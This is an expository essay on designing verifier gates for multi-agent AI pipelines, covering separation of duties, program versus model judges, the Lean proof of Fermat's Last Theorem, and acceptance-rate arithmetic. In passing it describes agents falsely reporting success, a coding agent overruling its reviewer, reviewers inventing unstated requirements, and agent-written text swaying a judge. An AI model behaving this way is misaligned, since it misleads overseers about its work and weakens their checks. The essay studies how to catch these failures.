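Cognition's case for a single writer goes back to *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), which argued that "actions carry implicit decisions". Suppose one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird while another builds the bird. Each has to choose a visual style, and if neither can see the other's work, the styles may not match. In 2026 Yan still held that multi-agent systems work best when writes stay "single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes while others contribute information and criticism.

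A revenue report could have the same problem. If a verifier changed 25% to 15% in the first sentence while the author was writing a conclusion about revenue "growing by a quarter", the report would contradict itself.

A pipeline can follow Yan's advice about who writes the work and still have a binding gate, because the gate controls who releases it. The author makes every change, and the verifier decides whether the result goes out. With a binding gate, Devin could no longer overrule a reviewer and deliver the work anyway.

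### The case for letting the verifier write

If the verifier writes the final version and is the only component that can save to the final store, the author and other agents cannot edit the result between approval and release. When a user finds an error, the developer also knows which component wrote the sentence.

Letting the verifier write the final result also avoids losing corrections on the way back to the author. By the time the verifier rejects the revenue draft, it has read in the annual report that 2024 revenue was 400 million. A read-only verifier has to explain this to another agent, which may misunderstand. Yan describes a similar problem in coding tools from 2024, in which a large model wrote instructions for an edit and a small model rewrote the file. A slight ambiguity in the instructions could lead the small model to make the wrong change. Developers have since tended to use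 a single model to decide on an edit and make it.

Authors can also ignore good criticism. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) cites an experiment that compared a pipeline that had a dedicated reviewer with an open discussion among agents. The reviewer's precision was higher, at 0.861 against 0.644, but the pipeline performed worse because the reviewer's criticisms were less likely to affect the final answer.

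A binding gate stops such an author from publishing the 25%, but the author can still waste all its attempts. The user then gets an abstention even though the verifier could have supplied the right number. Letting the verifier write the result therefore makes the most sense when it already has the correct answer and another round would be slow or expensive.

### When checking becomes self-repair

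Anything the verifier adds also needs to be checked. Suppose it corrects the reply to "Revenue grew 15% in fiscal 2025, the fastest growth in the company's history". The percentage is right, but the annual report covers only three years, so it cannot support the claim about the company's history. If the verifier releases its own text, that claim reaches the user unchecked.

Nguyen and Tran keep their verifier read-only so that it can't quietly repair failed code and then record a successful check. They argue that such a repair turns independent confirmation into self-repair. It also makes the log misleading, because the log no longer shows whether the original work passed or the verifier had to fix it.

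These two problems need different remedies. A log of every edit would show that the verifier changed the code, but the verifier would still be judging its own work. Nguyen and Tran's design makes repair a separate job. When a claim fails, the system creates a record that names an owner for the repair and a next action, and the repaired claim then goes back to the verifier. They support this design by reasoning and did not run a verifier that writes for comparison.

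*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* provides some evidence of the harm bad corrections can do. In its experiments, one model answers a question, a reviewer may reject the answer, and the first model may then revise it. The study records whether each rejection led to a repair, damaged a correct answer or changed nothing. A mid-priced reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and damaged no correct answers.

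When a model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer in the study, but accuracy did not improve significantly. It rejected 2.1 times as many answers as the reviewer from the other model family and repaired only a third as many. It also rejected 35% of its own correct answers. Whenever the answering model followed one of these mistaken criticisms, the new answer was wrong, and the rest did no harm only because the answering model ignored them.

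This is a reason to be cautious about Cognition's numbers, since a reviewer can find many errors without improving the finished work. It also shows how much depends on who has authority when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the draft correctly says 15% and the verifier wrongly believes the answer is 25%:

- With an advisory reviewer, the author can keep 15% and deliver it.
- With an approving verifier, the author can keep 15%, but the verifier may go on rejecting it until the pipeline abstains. If the author gives in, 25% goes out.
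- With a writing verifier, 25% goes out immediately.

If the verifier writes the final result, the agent that wrote the draft has no chance to resist a bad correction. This arrangement improves accuracy only if the verifier fixes more wrong drafts than the number of correct drafts it spoils.

### Separation of duties

The objection to self-approval predates language models. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military security focused on keeping information secret, while businesses mainly needed to prevent fraud and error in their records. Businesses relied heavily on separation of duty. For example, a company has different people authorise an order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment, because an employee who controlled every step could pay for goods that never arrived.

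Separation of duty also catches honest mistakes. Clark and Wilson pointed out that a computer can check whether its records agree with one another, but usually cannot directly check whether they match the outside world. Involving different people makes it more likely that someone will notice a mismatch. The revenue draft, for example, agrees with the research agent's notes but not with the annual report.

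Clark and Wilson applied the same principle to software, arguing that a person who certifies a procedure for changing data should not also have the right to run it. By analogy, a verifier that certifies final results should not produce them.

A more flexible version, called dynamic separation of duties, applies the rule to each item separately. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue checks for others, but may never issue a check for a voucher they prepared. In an agent pipeline, a model could edit one draft and approve another, as long as it never approved its own edit.

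The analogy is limited because separation of duty breaks down among employees when they collude, whereas two instances of the same model can make the same mistake without colluding.

### Checking the verifier's edits

One compromise, based on dynamic separation, is to let the verifier edit a draft but require a different checker to approve the edit. The controller saves the edited text as a new draft with its own hash and lists the verifier as its author. It then sends the draft to a checker that did not help write it and has not seen the first verifier's opinion. EULER takes a similar precaution when it reruns a proof or program, giving the replayer the files but not the original agent's judgement that the run succeeded.

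In the revenue example, the second checker would open the annual report and confirm the 15%. It would find no support for "the fastest growth in the company's history" and reject the edited reply. Under the weak rule, which requires only that a claim be plausible and have a citation, the checker would approve the whole sentence.

*ActuBench* (2026) reports how often repaired questions passed a second review in a pipeline that generates practice problems in actuarial science. One agent writes the question and correct answer, another writes the wrong options for multiple-choice questions, and a third reviews the result. The reviewer flagged roughly three in five questions on the first pass. The first agent then had one chance to repair each flagged question, and about three-quarters of the repaired questions passed the second review.

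That means that out of every 100 questions, about 60 needed repair, of which about 45 then passed and 15 still failed. A pipeline that accepted every repair without rechecking it would have released those 15 as sound. *ActuBench* keeps them in its collection with a failure label, whereas a fail-closed gate would withhold them. These figures are limited evidence for the compromise because the original author made the repairs, and a verifier's own edits might fail more or less often. A pass also means only that the reviewer found no remaining fault, not that the question was correct.

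The choice of second checker matters too. Yan argues that two agents running the same model differ more than one might expect if they have seen different material. *ActuBench* and *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* report less encouraging results for models that check their own output. In preliminary tests for *ActuBench*, a model flagged far fewer problems in questions it had written itself. A checker from a different model family is therefore the safer choice, if it is capable enough. The weakest reviewer in the *Reviewer Capability* study changed none of 100 final answers and doubled the system's token use.

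If the second verifier may also edit, its changes need a third verifier, and so on. The controller can end this chain by allowing the second verifier only to accept or reject, and by counting each edit as one of the pipeline's limited attempts. This makes the first verifier another author and the second an ordinary read-only verifier. The compromise still allows direct corrections but requires an extra check for every edit.

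A designer can make that check easier by restricting what the first verifier may write. For the revenue draft, the verifier could submit a short correction that replaces 368 million with 400 million and cites the page and the column heading "2024". The controller can insert the number exactly as given, and ordinary code can recompute the growth rate as 15%. No other model has to interpret an instruction, so the misunderstanding Yan describes cannot arise. The second checker only has to confirm that 400 million appears under the right heading and that the rest of the reply fits the new percentage. A correction that requires rewriting an explanation is harder to restrict this way, so the verifier can return the draft to the author with its reasons.

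## What can a verifier check, and what does it need to see?

A verdict is only as reliable as the check behind it. The table sorts checks by what they can establish and gives a kind of error that each one misses.

| What the check establishes | Who can decide it | An error it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Form: the reply has the required fields in the required format | A program | A wrong number in the right format |
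| Agreement with a source: the cited document supports the claim | A program for exact values, a model judge for paraphrases | A source that is itself wrong or out of date |
| A recomputed value: the calculation gives the same result again | A program, once the inputs are fixed | Wrong inputs or the wrong formula |
| State: a file or database contains what it should | A program, if someone has specified the right contents | A harmful change somewhere the check does not look |
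| Formal proof: the theorem follows from the axioms | A program | A theorem that differs from the one the user meant |
| Open-ended quality: the work is clear, useful or within a loosely worded policy | A model judge or a person | Any fault the judge misreads or has no criterion for |

Of these, only a check against the source would expose the error in the 25% revenue draft.

### Programs and model judges compared

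A format check is exact and takes little compute, but it can reject correct answers as well as pass wrong ones. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) tested six language models on extracting the camera, lens and four settings from photo descriptions, such as "Shot with Canon EOS R5 at f/2.8, ISO 400", and returning them as JSON. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that were returned. One model, Qwen-7B, scored 0.421 when a strict program rejected every badly formatted reply, and 0.588 when another program first removed surrounding text and repaired the punctuation, so the strict check had been discarding many correct answers. Even after these repairs, the best model scored only 0.745, and no format check would catch the remaining errors.

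Programs have a clearer advantage when the result is a change to a file or application. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate desktop software, compared two automatic verifiers using the same checklist with human verdicts on 120 finished tasks. Code that read the application's stored data matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the code matched 97.3% and the judge 92.2%, but one misjudged item can reverse the verdict on a whole task. The judge often had to work from screenshots, in which a near miss can look like success.

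*Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, found a similar pattern in a small sample. Fixed rules decided whether an agent had reached some stages of the work, and a model judged the stages that required understanding. A human expert reviewed 120 of these decisions and disagreed with seven, all made by the model. The model was too strict in six of the seven.

But a program can only apply the rule it was given, and it is hard to write a rule that checks whether an answer agrees with a source. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested 1,917 agent runs with a program that checked whether the answer was grounded in the agent's tool results, and with a model judge that checked whether those results supported every factual claim. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. *AgentLTL* concludes that the judge treated the program's test as necessary but not sufficient. The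 reported agreement of 77.6% doesn't fit that conclusion, because it implies that both accepted only about 2.5% of the answers, so most of the answers the judge accepted had failed the program's test. The two verifiers were measuring different things, and without human labels nobody can tell which was closer to the truth.

A verifier can use different checks for different kinds of claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that does this. If the claim is that a stored savings goal is $20,000, code looks up the value and compares it. If the claim is that a report attributes February's overspending to one-off purchases, a model reads only the claim and the cited passage, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. Removing the model's check lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.03. Giving the model exact claims as well,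 such as the savings goal, made no measurable difference, although the test included few of them. A strong model may therefore handle simple lookups about as well as code does, and judging paraphrase is the harder task.

Neither kind of check helps if the source is wrong, as when Danus relied on an erroneous published definition.

### Judging quality

Model judges are least reliable when the criterion is loosely defined. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of agents that analyse changing data, compared a model judge with human annotators on 300 answers. The judge and the annotators agreed 98.4% of the time on whether claims were faithful to the reference material, 94.5% on whether the answer covered the required points, and 76.0% on the answer's quality.

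That gap might reflect disagreement among people about quality, but a judge can also fail where people agree. *PROBE* (2026) tested a judge on four agent policies that a simple rule could not capture. The human annotators disagreed on only one case. The judge flagged violations in 159 of the remaining 207 cases (77%), and its agreement with the humans was close to chance. As a gate, it would have rejected most of the work for reasons that people did not share.

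Better criteria can bring a verifier's judgments closer to those of humans. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that carry out tasks on websites. They credit about half of its improvement in agreement with humans to the design of its rubric, the list of criteria it scores. One model call writes the rubric from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did. When a single call both wrote the rubric and scored the agent, it tended to write criteria that suited the agent's behaviour. Models also invented requirements that the user had never stated, so an agent could lose points after doing everything the user asked.

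A rubric written in advance cannot list every way an agent might go wrong. For example, an agent might buy the right laptop but add a warranty nobody requested. Rosset and colleagues therefore run a separate pass that looks for unrequested side effects. Their finished verifier wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for one earlier verifier and at least 45% for another.

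Even when the evidence is plain, a verifier and a person may interpret a criterion differently. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 cases, out of 2,586, in which Sauron disagreed with human labels. In 62, the disagreement was about what the criterion meant. Sauron usually applied the stricter interpretation, for example failing a whole criterion because of one subclause. Clearer criteria might resolve such disagreements, but more evidence would not.

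### What the Fermat proof establishes

A formal proof is the strongest check in the table. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days. The final theorem depends on 29,511 intermediate theorems in about 13 million lines of code.

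The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which divides a proof into "cards" with one statement each. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the platform checks each card's proof separately and assumes the statements of the cards that proof builds on. This lets one agent use a lemma while another is still trying to prove it. Once every card that Fermat's Last Theorem depended on had a proof, the platform marked the theorem "Proved".

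That mark was the sum of thousands of separate checks, and nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. When a colleague asked whether the theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then ran a series of further checks:

- They recompiled all 29,511 cards from source, outside the platform.
- They built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, or if any proof contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.
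- They ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the proved statement was identical to one in a separate reference file, and then replayed the entire proof through the kernel.
- They ran nanoda, a second version of the kernel that other programmers wrote independently in another language. It accepted every declaration, which makes it less likely that a bug in the first kernel let an error through.

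All of these checks are programs, and none can decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as Fermat's Last Theorem, so a person has to read it. That was easy here because the humans on the team had written the goal themselves, in one line about whole numbers. The build also uses that statement to derive the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

The agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements, which were harder to read. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several that were false. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the lemma could not have made the final theorem false. But agents could have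 wasted days trying to prove it, or proving results that depended on it.

The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem's name matches what it states. Some results in the proof are named after famous theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others, but cover only the special cases that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns that none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". A mathematician who reused "Ribet's theorem" because of its name could be misled, but the final theorem is unaffected because its statement mentions none of these results.

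### How a true theorem can be the wrong one

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a standard theorem to illustrate the problem: every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. A Lean translation must add that the set is not empty. Without that condition, the statement is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, but its kernel would never accept a proof of it, so the mistake should eventually be noticed.

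Swapping "there is a point x" and "for every y" is more dangerous. In the correct version, there is a point x in the set such that, for every y in the set, f(y) ≤ f(x). In the swapped version, for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any function because x can be y. An agent could prove this in one line, the kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the pipeline would release a trivial result labeled as the real theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three versions.

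The source statement can also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks to test such translations, and flagged 18 that were false as printed or had lost necessary context during extraction. A verifier that compares a translation with its source would approve a faithful translation of a false statement.

Sometimes the user also cares how a statement is proved. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) deals with Lean versions of the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*. Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as equivalent, so it accepts a short argument from symmetry in place of Euclid's. To catch such substitutions, the paper uses scripts to check that the formal steps come in Euclid's order and cite the results he cites, and a separate judgement of whether each step means the same as the corresponding sentence in Euclid.

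### Separate gates for meaning and proof

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for competition and research problems that turns this division into two gates. A worker agent drafts a solution, which counts as a result only if it passes both. The first gate is Comparator, which Anthropic also used. It builds the worker's proof in isolation, confirms that the theorem matches a trusted statement, limits the axioms and runs the kernel. The second is a reviewer, a language model that checks whether the worker misread the problem or satisfied the wording of the task without doing the intended work.

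The reviewer receives the original problem, a frozen copy of the draft, the acceptance criteria and the controlling program's summary of the round. It does not receive the worker's reasoning or conversation history, and it cannot edit the draft.

In the Fermat project, people had fixed the goal in advance. Physics problems are harder because they come as text and diagrams, so agents must first write the Lean statement themselves. A reviewer compares the statement with the original problem and rejects it if it omits a physical law or a value from a figure, is true by definition, or assumes the answer. The system then freezes the statement and lets the worker fill in only the proof, so a worker that fails to prove the theorem cannot replace it with a weaker one.

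Comparator's verdict is only as good as this frozen statement, which depends on a model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not fully measure how often their reviewer wrongly accepts or rejects a draft. People can therefore trust the strict gate too much if they forget that a less strict one came before it.

### A gate that never hears the agent's story

A verifier can apply the right kind of check and still go wrong because of what it is shown. For example, an agent's explanation of its own work may persuade the verifier. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate designed to prevent this. The system's agents carry out long tasks in office software, mostly by writing code that reads and changes the underlying files. When the main agent announces that it has finished, the system starts a fresh "finish gate", which receives the user's exact instruction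 and access to the machine, but none of the main agent's messages, plans or reasons for stopping. The gate can run commands and read files, but its editing tools are blocked.

The gate must check the result directly, in the place the user named. In one task, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had saved only eight. The gate opened the calendar's own data, counted the events and sent the work back to the agent, which gets up to three rounds of correction. A verifier that relied on the agent's report, or on the file the agent had prepared, could easily have missed the error.

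Yang and colleagues ran the system on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks with known correct outcomes. The main agent declared 105 of them finished. The table compares the gate's final verdicts with the benchmark's scores.

| | Fully correct | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejected it | 1 | 8 |

The gate's rejections were rarely wrong, and it passed nearly all the good work. But it also passed 68 of 76 flawed results, about 90%. Only 28 of the 96 results it passed were fully correct.

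The gate's independence from the agent's account did not help with most of these errors, because the gate and the agent read the same sources in the same way. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A fresh model may misread a confusing instruction just as the first one did, reach the same wrong value and take the match as confirmation. Yang and colleagues examined all 79 tasks that fell short, including three that never reached the gate. They attributed 38 mainly to faulty reasoning by the agent and classed only 14 as errors that the gate should have caught by checking the structure of the result, such as work saved in the wrong place.

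They conclude that a gate of this kind can check structure but not values unless it has the right answers to compare with. In one of their examples, though, the gate did catch a wrong value. It recomputed the status of all 40 sales leads in a customer database from the original records, and found that the agent had taken one status from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email, corrected the entry and earned full marks. So a second reading can catch a wrong value when the first error was a slip, but it is much less likely to help when both models share a misunderstanding.

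The gate still seems to have been worth having. Without it, the system fully completed 25 tasks instead of 29, and its average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. The four-task difference could be partly due to chance.

### The question, the answer and the evidence

Withholding the agent's story is useful only if the verifier keeps everything it needs to reach its own view. Kotte's camera experiment shows how much can depend on one missing input. PromptPort trains a small model to estimate whether each extracted value is correct, and then uses these estimates to choose among the answers of several language models, or to leave a field blank. Kotte tried the verifier with different inputs:

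| What the verifier received | F1 of the final output |
|---|---|
| The description of the photograph only | 0.685 |
| The proposed answer only | 0.695 |
| Both | 0.890 |

The best single language model scored 0.685 under strict formatting rules, so a verifier that saw only one of the two inputs added almost nothing. Repairing the format alone raised that model's score to 0.745, so both of the one-input verifiers did worse than simple clean-up. The comparisons may not all have started from the same baseline, but the advantage of seeing both inputs is far too large for that to explain.

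In this task the user's query is also the evidence. "Canon EOS R5" is a plausible camera, and only the description can show whether it is the right one. In the revenue example the evidence is the annual report, which is separate from the question. A verifier that had the question and the 25% reply but not the report would be in much the same position as Kotte's verifier without the description.

A verifier may also need the execution trace, the record of each action the agent took and what its tools returned, because some requirements can't be checked from the final result alone. Sanayei and colleagues give the example of a household budget report for which the agent had to consult a particular bank account before stating a total. The report could contain the right total even if the agent guessed, and only the trace shows whether it looked at the account.

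Sauron identified unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96 when it could consult both the trace and the final state of the files. Removing access to the trace lowered the score by 0.15, the largest drop of any change tested. Putting the entire trace into the model's input, instead of letting it search for relevant parts, raised the score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

The 0.15 probably overstates the loss for everyday work, because the test set included faults planted by the researchers, many of them visible only in the trace. On ordinary personal-assistant tasks, a rival verifier, Gandalf, scored 0.92 without the trace, compared with Sauron's 0.96. A pipeline can often do without the trace if only the final file matters, but it needs the trace to enforce rules about how the work was done.

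A verifier that has the trace may still use it poorly. Sanayei and colleagues gave Gandalf the full trace and tested it on clean runs and runs with planted faults. It caught 74% of the faults and raised false alarms on 7% of clean runs, while Sauron caught 97% and raised false alarms on 2%. When the planted fault was a contradiction between the agent's claims and the final files, Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. To catch such a fault, a verifier has to compare the record with the files, and a long log can distract from that. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that model judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had left its environment intact. The judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log.

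### Records without persuasion

StateAct withholds the agent's history and Sauron depends on it, but the two designs conflict less than they seem to. A history contains both the agent's own account, including its plans, its reasons and its statement that the job is done, and the controlling program's log of each command and its result. The agent can write anything in its account, but it cannot change the logged results if it has no write access to the log.

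A designer can therefore give the verifier the log without the commentary. For the revenue draft, the useful entry is the page of the annual report that the research agent opened, with its column headings. The agent's note that 368 million is "fiscal 2024" is the claim in dispute. If the verifier must see such notes, it can treat them as claims to test. Sauron works this way, and rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve.

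This separation is imperfect because agents write files and search queries as well as explanations, so a log can contain text that sways a model judge. Sanayei and colleagues list this as a weakness of their system and did not test the system against agents trained to exploit this weakness.

The order in which the verifier sees the material can also limit the author's influence. Rosset and colleagues score the work twice, first from the record of the agent's actions and again with the relevant screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claimed. A discrepancy between the two scores can reveal that the agent reported a success that never happened. They also score separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result. An agent that does everything right but reaches a login page it has no password for can earn full marks for its work, although the task has failed.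 A gate on final results should use the score for the result, while the controller can use the score for the agent's work to help decide whether another attempt is worthwhile.

Too little context also causes errors, as when Cognition's reviewer objects to a choice the user had requested. The verifier therefore needs all the user's instructions, including any given during the work, even if it sees none of the author's replies.

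### Errors of assembly

A pipeline can check each fact in an answer separately and still release a false answer. Suppose a verifier has approved two facts about the company: revenue grew 15% in fiscal 2025, and profit doubled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025. A writing agent combines them as "In fiscal 2025, revenue grew 15% and profit doubled". Both original facts are correct, but the combined sentence is wrong because profit took two years to double.

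The papers that Danus writes from its verified facts can go wrong in the same way, so the system also checks each finished manuscript. Liu and colleagues found that the results and the overall line of argument were typically right, and that the errors were in the connections between facts. For example, one fact might depend on a slightly stronger result than the other had established, and the sentence linking them would hide the gap.

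If the verifier finds such a gap, the main agent is not allowed to invent an argument to fill it. It goes back to the fact graph, retrieves the facts and writes them out more accurately. Liu and colleagues accept that this makes the text longer. A paper that listed every fact would be safe but unreadable, and making it more readable adds new sentences that need checking.

A verifier may not be able to handle a long manuscript all at once, so Danus splits it into self-contained parts. Each part leads to one main result and lists the earlier results it relies on, so the verifier never has to judge a part whose assumptions are stated elsewhere. Splitting the manuscript this way means that each listed result has to match exactly what the earlier part proved.

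The Fermat project faced the same problem, but a program could solve it there. Prove2Me had checked its cards separately, and the single build then confirmed that they fitted together. Prose has no equivalent of that build, so the final check again depends on a model's judgement. In Danus's largest run, the verifier checked the manuscript section by section, and the system corrected the errors the verifier found. The human authors then found one lemma that the text treated as proved without a valid argument. The lemma was true and had a short proof, but the verifier had missed the gap.

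## When does a gate raise the share of correct results?

A verifier that misses some errors, as Danus's did with the unproved lemma, can still raise the share of correct results a pipeline releases. Whether it does depends on the share of drafts that are correct (p), the chance that the verifier accepts a correct draft (a), and the chance that it accepts a wrong one (b). The false acceptance rate is b, and the false rejection rate is 1 − a.

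### One verdict per draft

Suppose an author drafts answers to 100 questions like the revenue question and gets 60 right, so p = 0.6. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct drafts and 10% of the wrong ones. It releases 54 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 93% of the released answers are correct. In general:

share correct among released results = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If b is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the gate releases 24 wrong answers along with the same 54 correct ones, and the share of correct results falls to about 69%. That is still higher than the author's 60% without the gate.

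The share exceeds p when a is greater than pa + (1 − p)b, which is the verifier's acceptance rate over all drafts. That rate is a weighted average of a and b, so the condition reduces to a > b. A verifier that accepts everything, or flips a coin, has a = b and leaves the share at 60%. If b exceeds a, the gate lowers the share. This could happen with a verifier that only checks for citations, if the author tends to add more citations when it is unsure.

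The formula is easier to use as odds:

odds of correct to wrong after the gate = p/(1 − p) × a/b

In the example, the gate multiplies odds of 1.5 to 1 by nine, giving 13.5 to 1. Halving b to 0.05 doubles the odds to 27 to 1, or 96% correct. Raising a from 0.9 to 1 instead gives only 15 to 1, or 94%. To reach 99%, a verifier with a = 0.9 would need to accept fewer than about 1.4% of wrong drafts.

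In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) put a read-only verifier behind customer-service agents in a simulated shop. The agents handled 92 cases correctly and 137 wrongly. The verifier, which was given only the last few messages of each conversation, raised no objection to 76 of the correct cases and 54 of the wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore about 0.83 for correct cases (*a*) and about 0.39 for wrong ones (*b*). Keeping only the cases that passed raises the share correct from 40% to 58%.

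### The price in correct answers

The gate in the first example also refuses 6 of the 60 correct drafts. With a single attempt per question, a verifier that cannot edit drafts can only pass or refuse them, so it can never increase the number of correct answers a user receives.

A gate will lower the score on a benchmark that counts an abstention as a failure. Iyengar (2026) calculated this effect in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A language model estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct, and the gate refused any fix below 0.5. With one attempt per issue, the gate reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

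Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let V be the value of a correct answer and L the loss from a wrong one, and suppose an abstention is worth nothing. Leaving aside the cost of running the verifier, the gate pays off when

L/V > p(1 − a) / ((1 − p)(1 − b)).

In the example, the gate stops 36 wrong answers and refuses 6 correct ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does more than a sixth as much harm as a correct one does good. With a better author (p = 0.95), the same verifier stops only 4.5 wrong drafts per hundred and refuses 9.5 correct ones, so a wrong answer has to do at least twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

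Zhang, Xu and Chen also put a money value on their gate, but their formula leaves out this loss because it counts a correctly handled case as a success even if the verifier rejects it. The formula therefore overstates the gate's value to a user who gets nothing after a rejection.

### Retries on equally hard tasks

Retries can recover some of the refused answers. Suppose for now that every question is equally hard and each new draft is independent of the last. The gate releases each draft with probability s = pa + (1 − p)b, which is 0.58 in the example. With up to N attempts per question, the pipeline answers a share 1 − (1 − s)^N of the questions, which is 58% with one attempt, 82% with two and 93% with three.

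The share of those answers that are correct stays at 93%, because each new draft goes through the same verifier with the same odds. As the limit rises from one attempt to two and then three, correct answers per hundred questions rise from 54 to 77 and 86, and wrong answers rise from 4 to 5.7 and 6.4. With two attempts, the gated pipeline gives more correct answers than the unchecked author's 60. With no limit on attempts, it would need an average of 1/s, or about 1.7, per question.

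So making more attempts at the same level of strictness produces more answers without making them more reliable. To make the answers more reliable, a designer has to use a stricter verifier, with the extra attempts making up for the additional drafts it rejects. Many verifiers produce a score, and the designer chooses the minimum score a draft needs to pass. Raising that threshold lowers both a and b. If a stricter setting had a = 0.45 and b = 0.01, the pipeline would need about 3.6 attempts per question, but 98.5% of its answers would be correct.

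Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyze this trade-off for a single question. They describe a verifier by its ROC curve, which plots a against b for every possible threshold, and prove that accuracy depends only on p and that curve. As the threshold rises, a/b may keep rising or level off. If it levels off at nine, then at p = 0.6 more computing cannot raise the share of correct results above 93%. They also prove that results at lenient thresholds generally cannot show which will happen, so a team that plans to run a strict gate has to test it at the strict setting.

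They compared retrying until a draft passes with "best of N", which draws a fixed number of drafts and releases the highest-scoring one. Under mild assumptions, retrying is more accurate for the same average amount of computing, though both methods approach the same limit.

Small error rates also add up over several gated steps, as they can across Danus's 664 facts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a chain of n steps contains an accepted error as 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of accepted results that are wrong. With q at 6.9%, as in the example, a chain of ten steps has about a 51% chance of containing an accepted error. Without gates, an author that gets 60% of steps right would complete all ten correctly less than 1% of the time.

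### Retries on a mixture of easy and hard tasks

Retries lower the share of correct results when tasks vary in difficulty, as real tasks do. Suppose the author gets 80% of drafts right on half the tasks and none right on the other half. The verifier still has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The table shows the expected results for 100 tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Share of answers correct |
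|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 58.0 | 86% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 10.8 | 43.9 | 81% |
| 3 | 47.8 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 76% |
| 5 | 48.6 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 48.6 | 33.9 | 17.4 | 59% |
| No limit | 48.6 | 51.4 | 0 | 49% |

The pipeline answers most of the easy tasks within two attempts and then stops working on them. Almost all later attempts go to tasks the author cannot do, so the verifier can release a result for them only by accepting a wrong one. Going from three attempts to ten adds less than one correct answer and 19 wrong ones. Even with unlimited retries, the pipeline scores slightly above the 40% the author would have scored unchecked, but most of the gate's benefit is lost.

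*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) was an early test of whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed a set of tests, as many researchers hoped at the time. It used the original tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger test sets to determine which programs were actually correct. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could close the gap.

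They then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and charged a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. This happened for the same reason as in the table, which is that the models solved easy tasks quickly and false acceptances accumulated on the hard ones.

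The results in the table are similar. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If the harm is four times the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is eight times the benefit, the pipeline should not answer at all.

The same effect can contaminate training data, because developers often train models on answers that passed a verifier. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that a larger share of the passing answers is wrong when the author is worse at the task. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong when the author is right half the time (p = 0.5), but 91% are wrong when the author is right 1% of the time (p = 0.01).

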